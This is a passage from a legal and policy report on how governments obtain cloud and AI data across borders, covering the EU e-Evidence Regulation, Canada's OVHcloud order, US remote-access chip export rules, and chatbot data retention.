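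India relies more on officials to approve and review orders. Section 69 of its Information Technology Act lets the central and state governments order a company to intercept, monitor or decrypt data. A senior home affairs official normally signs the order and a committee of other officials reviews it, with no judge involved. Anyone who refuses to help can go to prison for up to seven years. Rules from 2009 limit the duty to decrypt to data that the company encrypted itself or holds the key to. The Act is less clear than British or Australian law about servers abroad.

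India also requires providers to keep records resembling a registry of compute customers. Since 2022, the cybersecurity agency CERT-In has required data centers, cloud companies and VPN services to record who their customers are, who owns them, which network addresses they use and why they want the service. Providers must keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves. CERT-In can demand them after a security incident, and it applies the rules to foreign companies that serve users in India. ExpressVPN and several competitors removed their servers from the country rather than keep these records.

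### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Authorities in one EU country can directly order a provider in another to hand over records, with a deadline of ten days or eight hours. The conditions depend on the type of record. A prosecutor can order the provider to disclose a user's identity details in any criminal investigation. For content and most traffic data, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

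A companion directive requires providers that offer services in the EU to name an office or legal representative there to receive orders, even if they have no other presence in Europe. This solves a problem that American and Canadian courts still face when a foreign company has no local staff or assets. If a provider ignores an order, EU countries must be able to fine it up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

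Under EU law, an authority that wants files a business keeps with a cloud company should normally send the order to the business. It can go to the cloud company if it cannot identify the business, or if asking the business might harm the investigation. The US Justice Department gives its prosecutors similar advice, but the advice is not a legal rule.

For content and traffic data, the authority must usually also notify the country where the provider has its office or representative. Officials there have ten days to refuse on limited grounds, such as press freedom or a manifest breach of fundamental rights. They receive no notice if the crime took place in the country that issued the order and the suspect lives there.

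The regulation also has a procedure for conflicts with the law of countries outside the EU. For example, an American AI company might object that US law forbids it to give a user's conversations directly to a foreign government. If the issuing authority insists, a court in that authority's country weighs the two countries' interests, and the company does not have to produce the data in the meantime. The provider cannot object merely because the data is outside the EU. The procedure covers any kind of record and the law of any country outside the EU, which makes it broader than the American statutory motion, which covers only content and only the laws of Britain and Australia.

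### Canada's order to OVHcloud

In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order from the Ontario Court of Justice in a national security investigation. The police had four IP addresses for OVHcloud servers in France, Britain and Australia. They wanted account information and metadata, but not content. The order named the French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary.

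A French law of 1968, often called the blocking statute, bars companies from giving certain economic information to foreign authorities except through official channels. OVHcloud's managers could face six months in prison, and fines could reach €90,000, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The French office that enforces the law wrote two letters warning that direct disclosure would be illegal. The French justice ministry offered to speed up a formal request from Canada, and OVHcloud preserved the data so it would be ready.

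On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. She held that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because it did business there as part of a global group. She found enough evidence that the subsidiary controlled the data, partly because it had once given police the details behind an IP address in Germany. She accepted that the French law applied, but saw little risk of prosecution because France had rarely enforced it. She also held that the police could choose between a production order and a request to France.

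The idea of virtual presence comes from *Brecknell*, a 2018 case in which the police wanted data from the American classified ads site Craigslist. Other Canadian courts have followed it. An Ontario court applied the same reasoning to the internet company GoDaddy, according to Mondaq's *Expanding the scope of production orders*. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* reports that a Quebec court ordered Snapchat to provide information in California that was not accessible from Canada.

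In *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands criticizes the OVHcloud ruling. He points out that Craigslist had promised to obey a Canadian order, while OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. That is a real difference, although OVHcloud's group has two data centers in Canada, which tie it more closely to the country than a website alone would. He also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent's records just because it once passed them on. The Missouri court that ruled against a German company's subsidiary relied on shared managers as well as past access. If courts rely on past cooperation alone, subsidiaries will have a reason to stop helping the police informally.

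His best argument is that nobody needed to break French law. The data was safe and France had offered to help. In July 2026 OVHcloud said French authorities could process a request within weeks. By then the dispute had lasted more than two years.

In October 2025, shortly before the deadline for handing over the data, OVHcloud asked a higher Ontario court to review the ruling. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. The companies said they would contest the charges. The case is a warning to customers who choose a European provider to avoid American law, because other countries where the provider does business can also demand their records.

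### What the two conventions add

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, open for signature since May 2022, would let police in one member country ask a provider in another directly for a customer's identity details. For traffic data, they would send an order through the other country's government, which would make the provider comply. Police would generally still need mutual legal assistance for content. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force and had two by mid-2025, from Serbia and Japan.

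Canada's Bill C-22, which reached third reading in the House of Commons in 2026, would allow Canada to enforce foreign authorities' decisions compelling the production of subscriber information or transmission data, according to Parliament's summary. A French investigator could then obtain a customer's identity from a Canadian provider by a route much like the one France wanted Canada to use for OVHcloud.

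Like the Budapest Convention, the UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its members to provide for production orders, but it would have a larger effect on requests between governments, because it could serve as a legal basis for cooperation between countries that have no treaty with each other. It covers electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, including crimes unrelated to hacking. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use it to pursue critics, though a country can refuse a request if it believes the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions.

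The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and in early 2026 it was still far short of forty. China signed it at the Hanoi ceremony in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention would therefore not help Kenyan police get a suspect's conversations from an American AI company unless the United States joined.

### How the regimes compare

The table covers criminal orders in the United States and the National Intelligence Law in China.

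| | Who authorizes a demand | What links the provider to the state | Records covered | Notice to the customer | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A judge for content; an agency, grand jury or court for identity details | US courts have power over the company, and it controls the data | Content and non-content | Allowed unless a judge forbids it | No control, undue burden, conflict with foreign law |
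| China | Intelligence officials | A Chinese company or citizen; the duty of foreign subsidiaries is disputed | Any relevant files | Forbidden | No court procedure |
| Britain | A minister and a judicial commissioner for content; usually an independent office for other records | Serves people in Britain or controls a system there | Content and non-content | Usually forbidden | Not reasonably practicable, including because of foreign law |
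| Australia (assistance and capability notices) | A police or ASIO chief; the attorney-general for new capabilities | Can be as little as one user in Australia | Technical help; content needs a warrant | Usually forbidden | Systemic weakness, unreasonable demand, foreign law |
| EU | A judge for content; a prosecutor for identity details | Offers services in the EU | Stored content and non-content | Required from the authority, which may delay it | Conflict with foreign law, immunity, press freedom |
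| Canada | A judge or justice of the peace | Physical or "virtual" presence, and possession or control of the data | Stored content and non-content | Allowed unless a judge forbids it | Unreasonable demand, or a law that protects the data |
| India (section 69) | A senior home affairs official | Unclear for foreign companies | Content, including decryption | Forbidden | The company does not control the key; no court procedure |

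For most customers, a government's link to the provider matters more than where the data is stored. The Nairobi firm can reduce its exposure to Chinese law by choosing a provider with no Chinese parent or staff. Avoiding British, Canadian and EU law this way is much harder, because a large provider will have customers in all three places.

Customers rarely learn of a demand in time to object, so they depend on whoever approves it to protect their interests. In Britain, Canada, the EU and the United States, a judge or another independent official must approve most demands for content. The Indian and Chinese powers in the table don't require this approval. Only the EU generally requires the authority making the demand to tell the affected person afterward.

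Identity details are easier to get than content in several of these systems, including the American and EU ones. The Canadian police asked only for information that would identify who was using OVHcloud's servers, not for any files on them.

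## How export controls create registries of compute customers

Police can get a customer's identity from a provider only if the provider has recorded it. A company that rents out AI chips may know little more than an email address and a working payment card. US export controls now push such companies to find out much more. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power they can supply to Chinese companies without a license. To tell whether it is within the limit, a company has to know who owns its customers and how many chips they use.

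The resulting records form a registry of compute customers. The provider keeps most of it, as account files and usage logs, but parts can go to the US government. The Nairobi research firm has no connection with China, but its cloud company in Abu Dhabi has to check that before leaving the firm out of the count.

### Earlier plans to identify cloud customers

In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude most customers and adjust it as technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases. Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in export controls and give officials early warning of dangerous advances in AI. They also saw an advantage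 over limits on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips at any time.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required US cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have had to collect names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in, and identify the real owners of corporate customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement on his first day.

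The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule made exceptions for small orders and approved data centers. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), BIS recognized that one company may own a data center, another guard it, a third own the chips and a fourth use them. A license that names only the buyer of the chips therefore reveals little about who uses them.

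BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. This meant a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip without a license could still rent one in Malaysia, because the bureau had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

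Congress has considered a law to close the gap. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still controls chips, not rentals, but it makes the license depend on who will use them. (It calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order.) Someone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a license if three things are true:

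- the chip will go into a data center that gives certain companies direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power;
- those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo;
- the person making the export or transfer knows this.

The embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, number more than 20 and include China, Iran and North Korea. Under the text of the rule, coverage depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on where the data center is, so a data center in Abu Dhabi with a large Chinese tenant is covered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the restrictions as covering data centers inside embargoed countries.

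"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count as one under the rule if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 Nvidia H200 chips in Abu Dhabi and 400 in Dubai from an operator that runs the two sites this way, the operator must count all 800 chips toward the limit.

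The rule also covers changes after the chips arrive. If a data center begins supplying Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, has to get a license, even if that party took no part in the original export. Likewise, if a company in Shenzhen bought the Nairobi firm, the firm's chips would start to count toward the limit, even though nobody had moved a chip or opened a new account.

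Operators that were already above the limit before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those without one by then must stop the service or "face future export restrictions." Applying by the deadline is not enough, so operators need to review their existing customers quickly. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains contestable claims about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Operators that might have to defend their past conduct therefore have a reason to keep their old customer files.

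Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on a social network or products in an online shop, are exempt. BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat.

The new control doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, because their owner has not exported them and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. If so, a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia without triggering the control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill in Congress as an attempt to cover some foreign access to computers in the United States, and says it would probably require more know-your-customer checks.

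### How many chips the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its maximum speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per number)

The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Manufacturers already count this way when they advertise a chip's speed in teraflops, so multiplying the advertised figure by the bit length gives the result. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The speed figure must exclude the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

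Nvidia lists the H200 at about 989.5 teraflops at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold of 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758, so a data center crosses it with about 758 H200s. The table applies the same calculation to other chips, using the manufacturers' speeds.

| Chip | Speed and bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 teraflops at 16 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
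| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 teraflops at 16 bits | 20,918 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 teraflops at 16 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300, in a 72-chip rack | 15,000 teraflops at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |

The first two rows are consistent with a separate January 2026 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips below 21,000 TPP. Two full racks of B300s stay under the limit, but three exceed it. Unless BIS raises the limit, each faster generation of chips will put smaller customers over it.

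TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A group of 758 H200s running at 40 percent of peak speed, which is fairly typical for training a large model, would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. Above that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Performing 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's AI order, would take more than ten years. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time, though many of them could run one for their own users.

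The threshold is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive each year without a license. However, that limit counted chips delivered to a buyer of any permitted nationality, while the new threshold counts computing power available to companies from particular countries.

The rule is less clear about whose chips the operator must add together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests a separate count for each customer, but Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate threshold for access by "companies" from those countries. Suppose four unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H200s in Abu Dhabi. Each has about 3.2 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they have about 12.7 million. A cautious operator would add them up, so it would have to identify its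 medium-sized customers as well as its largest ones.

### What an operator has to know about its customers

Under US export regulations, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts, so an operator can't escape the rule by not asking questions. BIS also states that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers.

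That duty is broader than the license test. The test depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, while the due diligence covers any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. If a Chinese investor owned a tenth of the Nairobi firm, that stake alone would not make the firm's chips count toward the limit, but the operator would still have to look into the stake.

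| Record | Why the operator needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's headquarters | Decides whether its chips count | Stated in the rule |
| Ultimate parent and its headquarters | The same | Stated in the rule |
| Other owners and anyone with control | Part of due diligence | Stated in the rule |
| Type and number of chips available to the customer, with dates | To calculate TPP and notice growth | Implied by the threshold |
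| Sites used and the links between them | To decide which chips to add together | Implied by the rule on linked data centers |
| The customer's own customers, if it resells | The rule covers indirect access | Implied |
| Purpose of the computing | To claim the recommender exemption | Implied, if the operator relies on the exemption |
| Registration papers, payment details, login addresses | To check that the other answers are true | Implied by due diligence |

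Most providers already keep usage records for billing, but ownership records are newer. A provider can sell computing for years without learning who controls a customer, and it may have to trace ownership through several holding companies to find out. It also has to repeat the check periodically, since ownership can change quickly.

Resellers make customers harder to identify. If the Abu Dhabi operator rents 1,000 chips to a Singapore company that rents them out again, the operator has to find out who the final users are. If the reseller refuses to identify them for commercial reasons, the operator can limit how many chips the reseller gets, insist on a contract that bars customers from the listed countries, or demand the names. A contract is cheaper, but it offers little protection if the operator ignores signs that the reseller is breaking it.

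The exemption for recommender systems could require the most intrusive records. A Chinese social media company might use one group of chips to rank videos and another to train a chatbot. An operator that wants to count only the second group needs evidence of what each group does. It could get a written statement from the customer or look for patterns in network traffic and power use that suggest training. Reading the customer's files would be more reliable, but it would expose content the operator otherwise has no reason to examine.

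Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves customers from the listed countries. That would make the threshold easier to calculate. It would also make the data center's layout reflect customers' nationality, so anyone who obtained the operator's network records could tell which customers it had classed as Chinese.

### How the records reach the US government

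License applications are one way the government gets information about compute customers. BIS reviews them case by case, and an operator asking to supply a Chinese company above the limit will have to explain who the company is and what it wants to do. BIS can ask for more information before it decides, which the applicant can hardly refuse, and it can attach conditions to a license, such as regular reports or audits.

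The rule also requires standing reports in some cases. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if whoever exports or transfers the chips reports to BIS. These reports can show which American companies are building data centers in the five countries, even if no investigator has asked.

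The general export regulations also require companies, including those abroad, to keep documents about controlled transactions, normally for five years, and to give them to BIS on request. Congress has given BIS the power to inspect records and issue subpoenas, but BIS needs a court to enforce a subpoena against a company that refuses to comply.

BIS also stations export control officers in several countries, including the Emirates, to check that chips and other controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be. An officer at the Abu Dhabi data center could count the chips and ask who uses them. These visits depend on the host state's cooperation. Under a 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put that company on a list of unverified recipients. After another 60 days, it can move to restrict the company's imports of American technology.

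An Emirati operator with no American office could probably ignore a US grand jury subpoena, but it would find a request from BIS much harder to ignore if it wanted more Nvidia chips. Export controls can therefore produce records that a court order could not, because operators hand them over to keep getting chips. This leverage weakens if the operator can get good chips elsewhere. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips also risks violating US export controls, but losing access to American suppliers is a weaker threat to a company that buys nothing from them.

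The Nairobi firm could appear in these records even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. If BIS asked the operator to show that it was below the limit, the operator would need to account for its Chinese customers and explain why it had left out the others. The obvious evidence would be a list of all its large customers and their owners. The law generally bars public disclosure of information BIS collects this way, but Congress and other federal agencies can get it in some circumstances.

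### How other governments can obtain them

The customer files that the export rule requires remain in the operator's systems, where any government with power over the company can demand them by ordinary means, such as a US subpoena or a Chinese intelligence request. The rule gives authorities more records to ask for, though it does not extend their powers to obtain them. An investigator who might once have obtained an email address and a card number can now also get a chart of the customer's owners.

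The rule may also spread copies of customer lists to other countries. It requires chip exporters as well as data centers to do due diligence, so an American server maker may ask a foreign operator who its tenants are before shipping anything. If the operator sends a list, US investigators can subpoena the server maker for it, and the operator may never learn of the subpoena. Banks, auditors and compliance consultants may keep copies too, and each copy is available to any government with jurisdiction over its holder.

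American export licenses can create customer records in China. A January 2026 rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security consider licensing exports of chips such as the H200 to Chinese buyers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one condition is that the buyer have know-your-customer procedures to screen users and prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. A Chinese data center that meets this condition will hold records of who uses its American chips. Chinese police and state security can demand those records, but the data center needs official approval to give them to foreign law enforcement, so Beijing may be able to obtain them more easily than Washington.

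### The case for the records

Remote rental of chips is the strongest reason to collect these records. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the gap that let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely when they could not import them. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the cloud a "path of least resistance" around the limits on chip exports. Giant data centers in Malaysia have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh argues that the US government chose most of this system, which is a fair point about blame, but the case for records still holds because officials have to know about legal rentals before they can limit them.

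In *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August 2026 that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The US government seems to have known little about this market, since with good registries it would not have needed to reconstruct it after the model appeared.

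Customer records are less useful against smuggling. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and suspicions that some of the chips went to China. A registry could give inspectors a reason to look for missing chips if, for example, an operator received 5,000 but its usage logs account for only 2,000. But an operator that helps smugglers can also invent customers, so a physical count of the chips would be better evidence than its logs.

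Egan and Heim's safety argument only partly fits the November rule. The registry could help a government notice a dangerous training run, because it records who has a large number of chips and for how long. But the rule limits only customers from the listed countries, so a reckless developer based in California, Paris or Nairobi could use any number of chips without a license under the new control. An operator might have that developer's details on file, but the rule gives the operator no reason to report the training run.

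### Objections on scope, cost and sovereignty

The main objection to the rule's scope is that an operator has to check many customers to find the few relevant ones. It can't know that the Nairobi firm is irrelevant until it checks who owns it. Because the threshold is low and operators may have to count several customers together, they can't safely check only the handful of companies that could train a leading model.

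Determined customers can still get around the rule. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s at each of ten data centers run by unconnected operators, for 7,500 chips in all, and stay below the limit at every one. Training one model across the sites would be slow and difficult, but the company could run trained models or smaller experiments at each site. It could also rent through a front company whose papers name a local owner. The rule would probably hinder large, open rentals more than secret ones, and honest customers would provide most of the accurate records.

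After the House passed the remote access bill, Wise (2026), in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected companies to need enhanced due diligence, customer verification and documentation of individual transactions. The November rule creates similar work. A large cloud company can spread the cost over many customers, while a small operator may turn away anyone with a complicated ownership structure. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the bill and a related proposal would probably limit AI development in the United States too. The November rule seems less likely to do so because it concerns chips in foreign data centers, though lost rentals abroad would mean fewer sales for American chipmakers.

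In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow and should be broadened. Industry groups and foreign governments, by contrast, are wary of a sweeping new American power over a service that crosses borders, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports. The bill would settle whether BIS has authority over remote access itself, a question the November rule avoids by regulating the chips. It would also give the bureau a basis for demanding customer records when no chip has been transferred.

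Foreign governments have more reason to object to the November rule than to an ordinary warrant for one account, because the rule affects how every data center with American chips deals with its customers. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. If the Emirates decided that its data centers should keep their customers' ownership secret, it would risk its supply of chips. The Nairobi firm has even less say, since neither it nor Kenya had any part in making the rule.

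BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. It could reduce the data operators collect by exempting customers with fewer than, say, 100 chips, and it could limit what other agencies may do with the records. A 100-chip threshold would spare most small research firms, but a Chinese company could avoid the data collection by keeping each of its front companies below it.

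## What AI companies hold about their users and who can demand it

Chatbot companies record what their users type, though no export rule requires it, so that users can return to old conversations and the companies can bill customers, fix faults and catch abuse. After a year of daily use, the Nairobi employee's chatbot account could reveal more about the research firm than its usage log in Abu Dhabi. A government can demand these records only while they exist, so what it can obtain depends as much on the company's deletion schedule as on the law.

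### The records behind an AI account

Some newer chatbot features create records that are hard to classify as content or non-content. Many chatbots keep notes about the user, called memory, that carry over from one conversation to the next. Agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel, log the pages they visit and the buttons they press.

Companies often change how long they keep user data. The retention periods below come from policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025. Some business customers can get a zero-retention contract, under which the company does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

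| Record | Content? | How long companies keep it | Does deletion or a zero-retention contract remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and age checks | No | Varies; an outside verification company may hold the document | Neither does |
| Name, payment and billing | No | While the account is open, then often for years for tax purposes | Neither does |
| Login addresses and device details | No | Often no published limit | Neither does |
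| Prompts and outputs | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days (OpenAI, Anthropic); up to five years if the user allows training (Anthropic); 18 months by default (Google's Gemini) | Deletion usually does, after a delay; the contract prevents storage |
| Uploaded files | Yes | As long as the conversation, or longer in a saved project | Only if the user deletes every saved copy; the contract may not cover file storage |
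| Memory | Mostly | Until the user deletes it | Deleting the original chat may leave the memory in place |
| Agent action logs | Partly | Up to 90 days after deletion (OpenAI's first browsing agent) | Deletion does, slowly, but websites the agent used keep their own logs |
| Conversations flagged for safety review | The text is; risk scores are unclear | Two years for text, seven for scores (Anthropic); up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen (Gemini) | Usually not; contracts often make an exception for abuse |

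Risk scores are hard to classify because software generates them from the conversation. A prosecutor could call a score the company's own business record. The company could reply that a high score for "explosives" reveals what the user was writing about and is therefore content, which US law defines as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

Flagging affects many people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, though some bans were for using the service from an unsupported country, not for what the user wrote. Other companies may also see the conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors read ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. If so, an investigator might be able to serve a legal demand on the contractor instead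 of OpenAI.

### Why retention decides what a government can get

Suppose the Nairobi employee deletes a conversation on 1 March and the company erases its copy 30 days later, so a warrant that arrives on 10 April is too late. If the FBI sends a preservation request on 20 March, however, the company must keep the conversation until 18 June, which gives prosecutors time to obtain the warrant. OpenAI warns investigators that without such a request it may not have kept the records.

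A lawsuit can suspend deletion for all of a provider's users. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and sessions they had marked temporary (Suarez and Mieczkowski, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). It also applied to users outside the United States. People had been relying on deletion. OpenAI reported receiving 751,976 deletion requests from users around the world in 2024 (*California privacy rights reporting*, 2026).

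The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, but the logs it had already set aside remained available to the court. In principle, a criminal warrant could also have covered those logs, because OpenAI still held conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

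In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified chat logs. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Stein reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest in their chats than people have in wiretapped phone calls, because users had voluntarily disclosed the chats to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business. The same reasoning would weaken the case for requiring a warrant when police demand chat logs.

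### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

Three rules apply only to the communication and computing services that the Stored Communications Act defines: the warrant requirement for content, the CLOUD Act's rule on data abroad, and the ban on giving content to foreign governments. Most specialists think chatbot companies qualify as such services. In *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (2026), Pervaiz notes that the same definitions help determine who must obey a Section 702 directive.

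Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and chatbot answers are clearly the content of electronic communications. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data sent between a person's browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is on the other end. They have also treated search queries as content. Pfefferkorn says the same reasoning applies to prompts, and that the chatbot's answer plainly concerns the substance of the exchange.

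Lawyers on a 2026 conference panel agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but conceded that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. In a murder case involving Snap and Meta, a California court held in 2024 that the companies fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' content for their own business purposes. That reasoning could also exclude a chatbot company that trains its models on users' conversations. If the reasoning holds, a business customer whose contract forbids training would have better statutory protection than an ordinary user. The California Supreme Court took up the case, and in February 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged it, in *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County*, to hold that the Act applies even to companies with such access.

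In December 2026, OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that the Act required the ChatGPT conversations of the attacker in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, to stay sealed. Survivors and relatives of victims are suing the company along with the British Columbia government, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026).

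OpenAI failed to prove in a civil dispute over secrecy that the Act applies, which is a narrower result than a ruling that it does not. The company could argue the matter more fully when the police demand someone's chats. Still, a prosecutor who wanted to avoid the Act's limits could now cite a federal judge who was not persuaded.

### What would apply if it does not

Without the Act, American investigators could try to get prompts with a grand jury subpoena, which needs no probable cause. The Constitution would be the main obstacle. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police had asked Google which phones were near a robbery. The Court held, six to three, that this was a search, and rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by letting Google store their location. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the principle extends to chat logs, especially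 when combined with *Warshak*, the 2010 ruling on stored email. The *Chatrie* decision also undercuts Stein's reasoning from five months earlier. But neither *Chatrie* nor *Warshak* involved a chatbot, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that federal courts had apparently not yet ruled whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chats.

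The employee in Nairobi could not count on the Constitution for protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, and courts have not settled whether a foreigner abroad can invoke it for data on an American server. For such users, the Act's warrant rule may be the only firm legal protection. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant for content, but a court could enforce a valid subpoena despite that policy.

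Storing records abroad would not give the company much protection either. Section 2713 would no longer apply, but prosecutors could use the older subpoena rule from the Bank of Nova Scotia case. The company would also lose the CLOUD Act's special motion to quash.

The Act also bars providers from voluntarily giving content to a government, with exceptions including emergencies and child abuse reports. If the Act did not apply, users would depend on the company's promises and on privacy law. Anthropic says it discloses user information to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency. Tech Jacks Solutions reports, based on reviews of Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy, that the policy also permits disclosure to police on a "good faith belief" without a court order. A company may not use all the discretion such a clause gives it, and the Act would currently limit that discretion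 if Anthropic is a covered provider.

Foreign police could benefit most if American law no longer barred OpenAI's US company from sharing content. The company already answers some foreign orders directly if they are valid where they were issued and consistent with American law. After such a change, the Kenyan police might get the employee's conversations without going through the US Department of Justice, but they would still need OpenAI's cooperation.

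In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), Pell and Salgado propose that Congress require a warrant for all content and add a definition of "processing services" suited to modern technology. Their proposal would also close gaps that, on some readings, let the government obtain opened or older content without a warrant.

### The first warrants for prompts

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from an investigation of child abuse sites on the dark web. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations knew the sites' administrator only by a username. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of its responses, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

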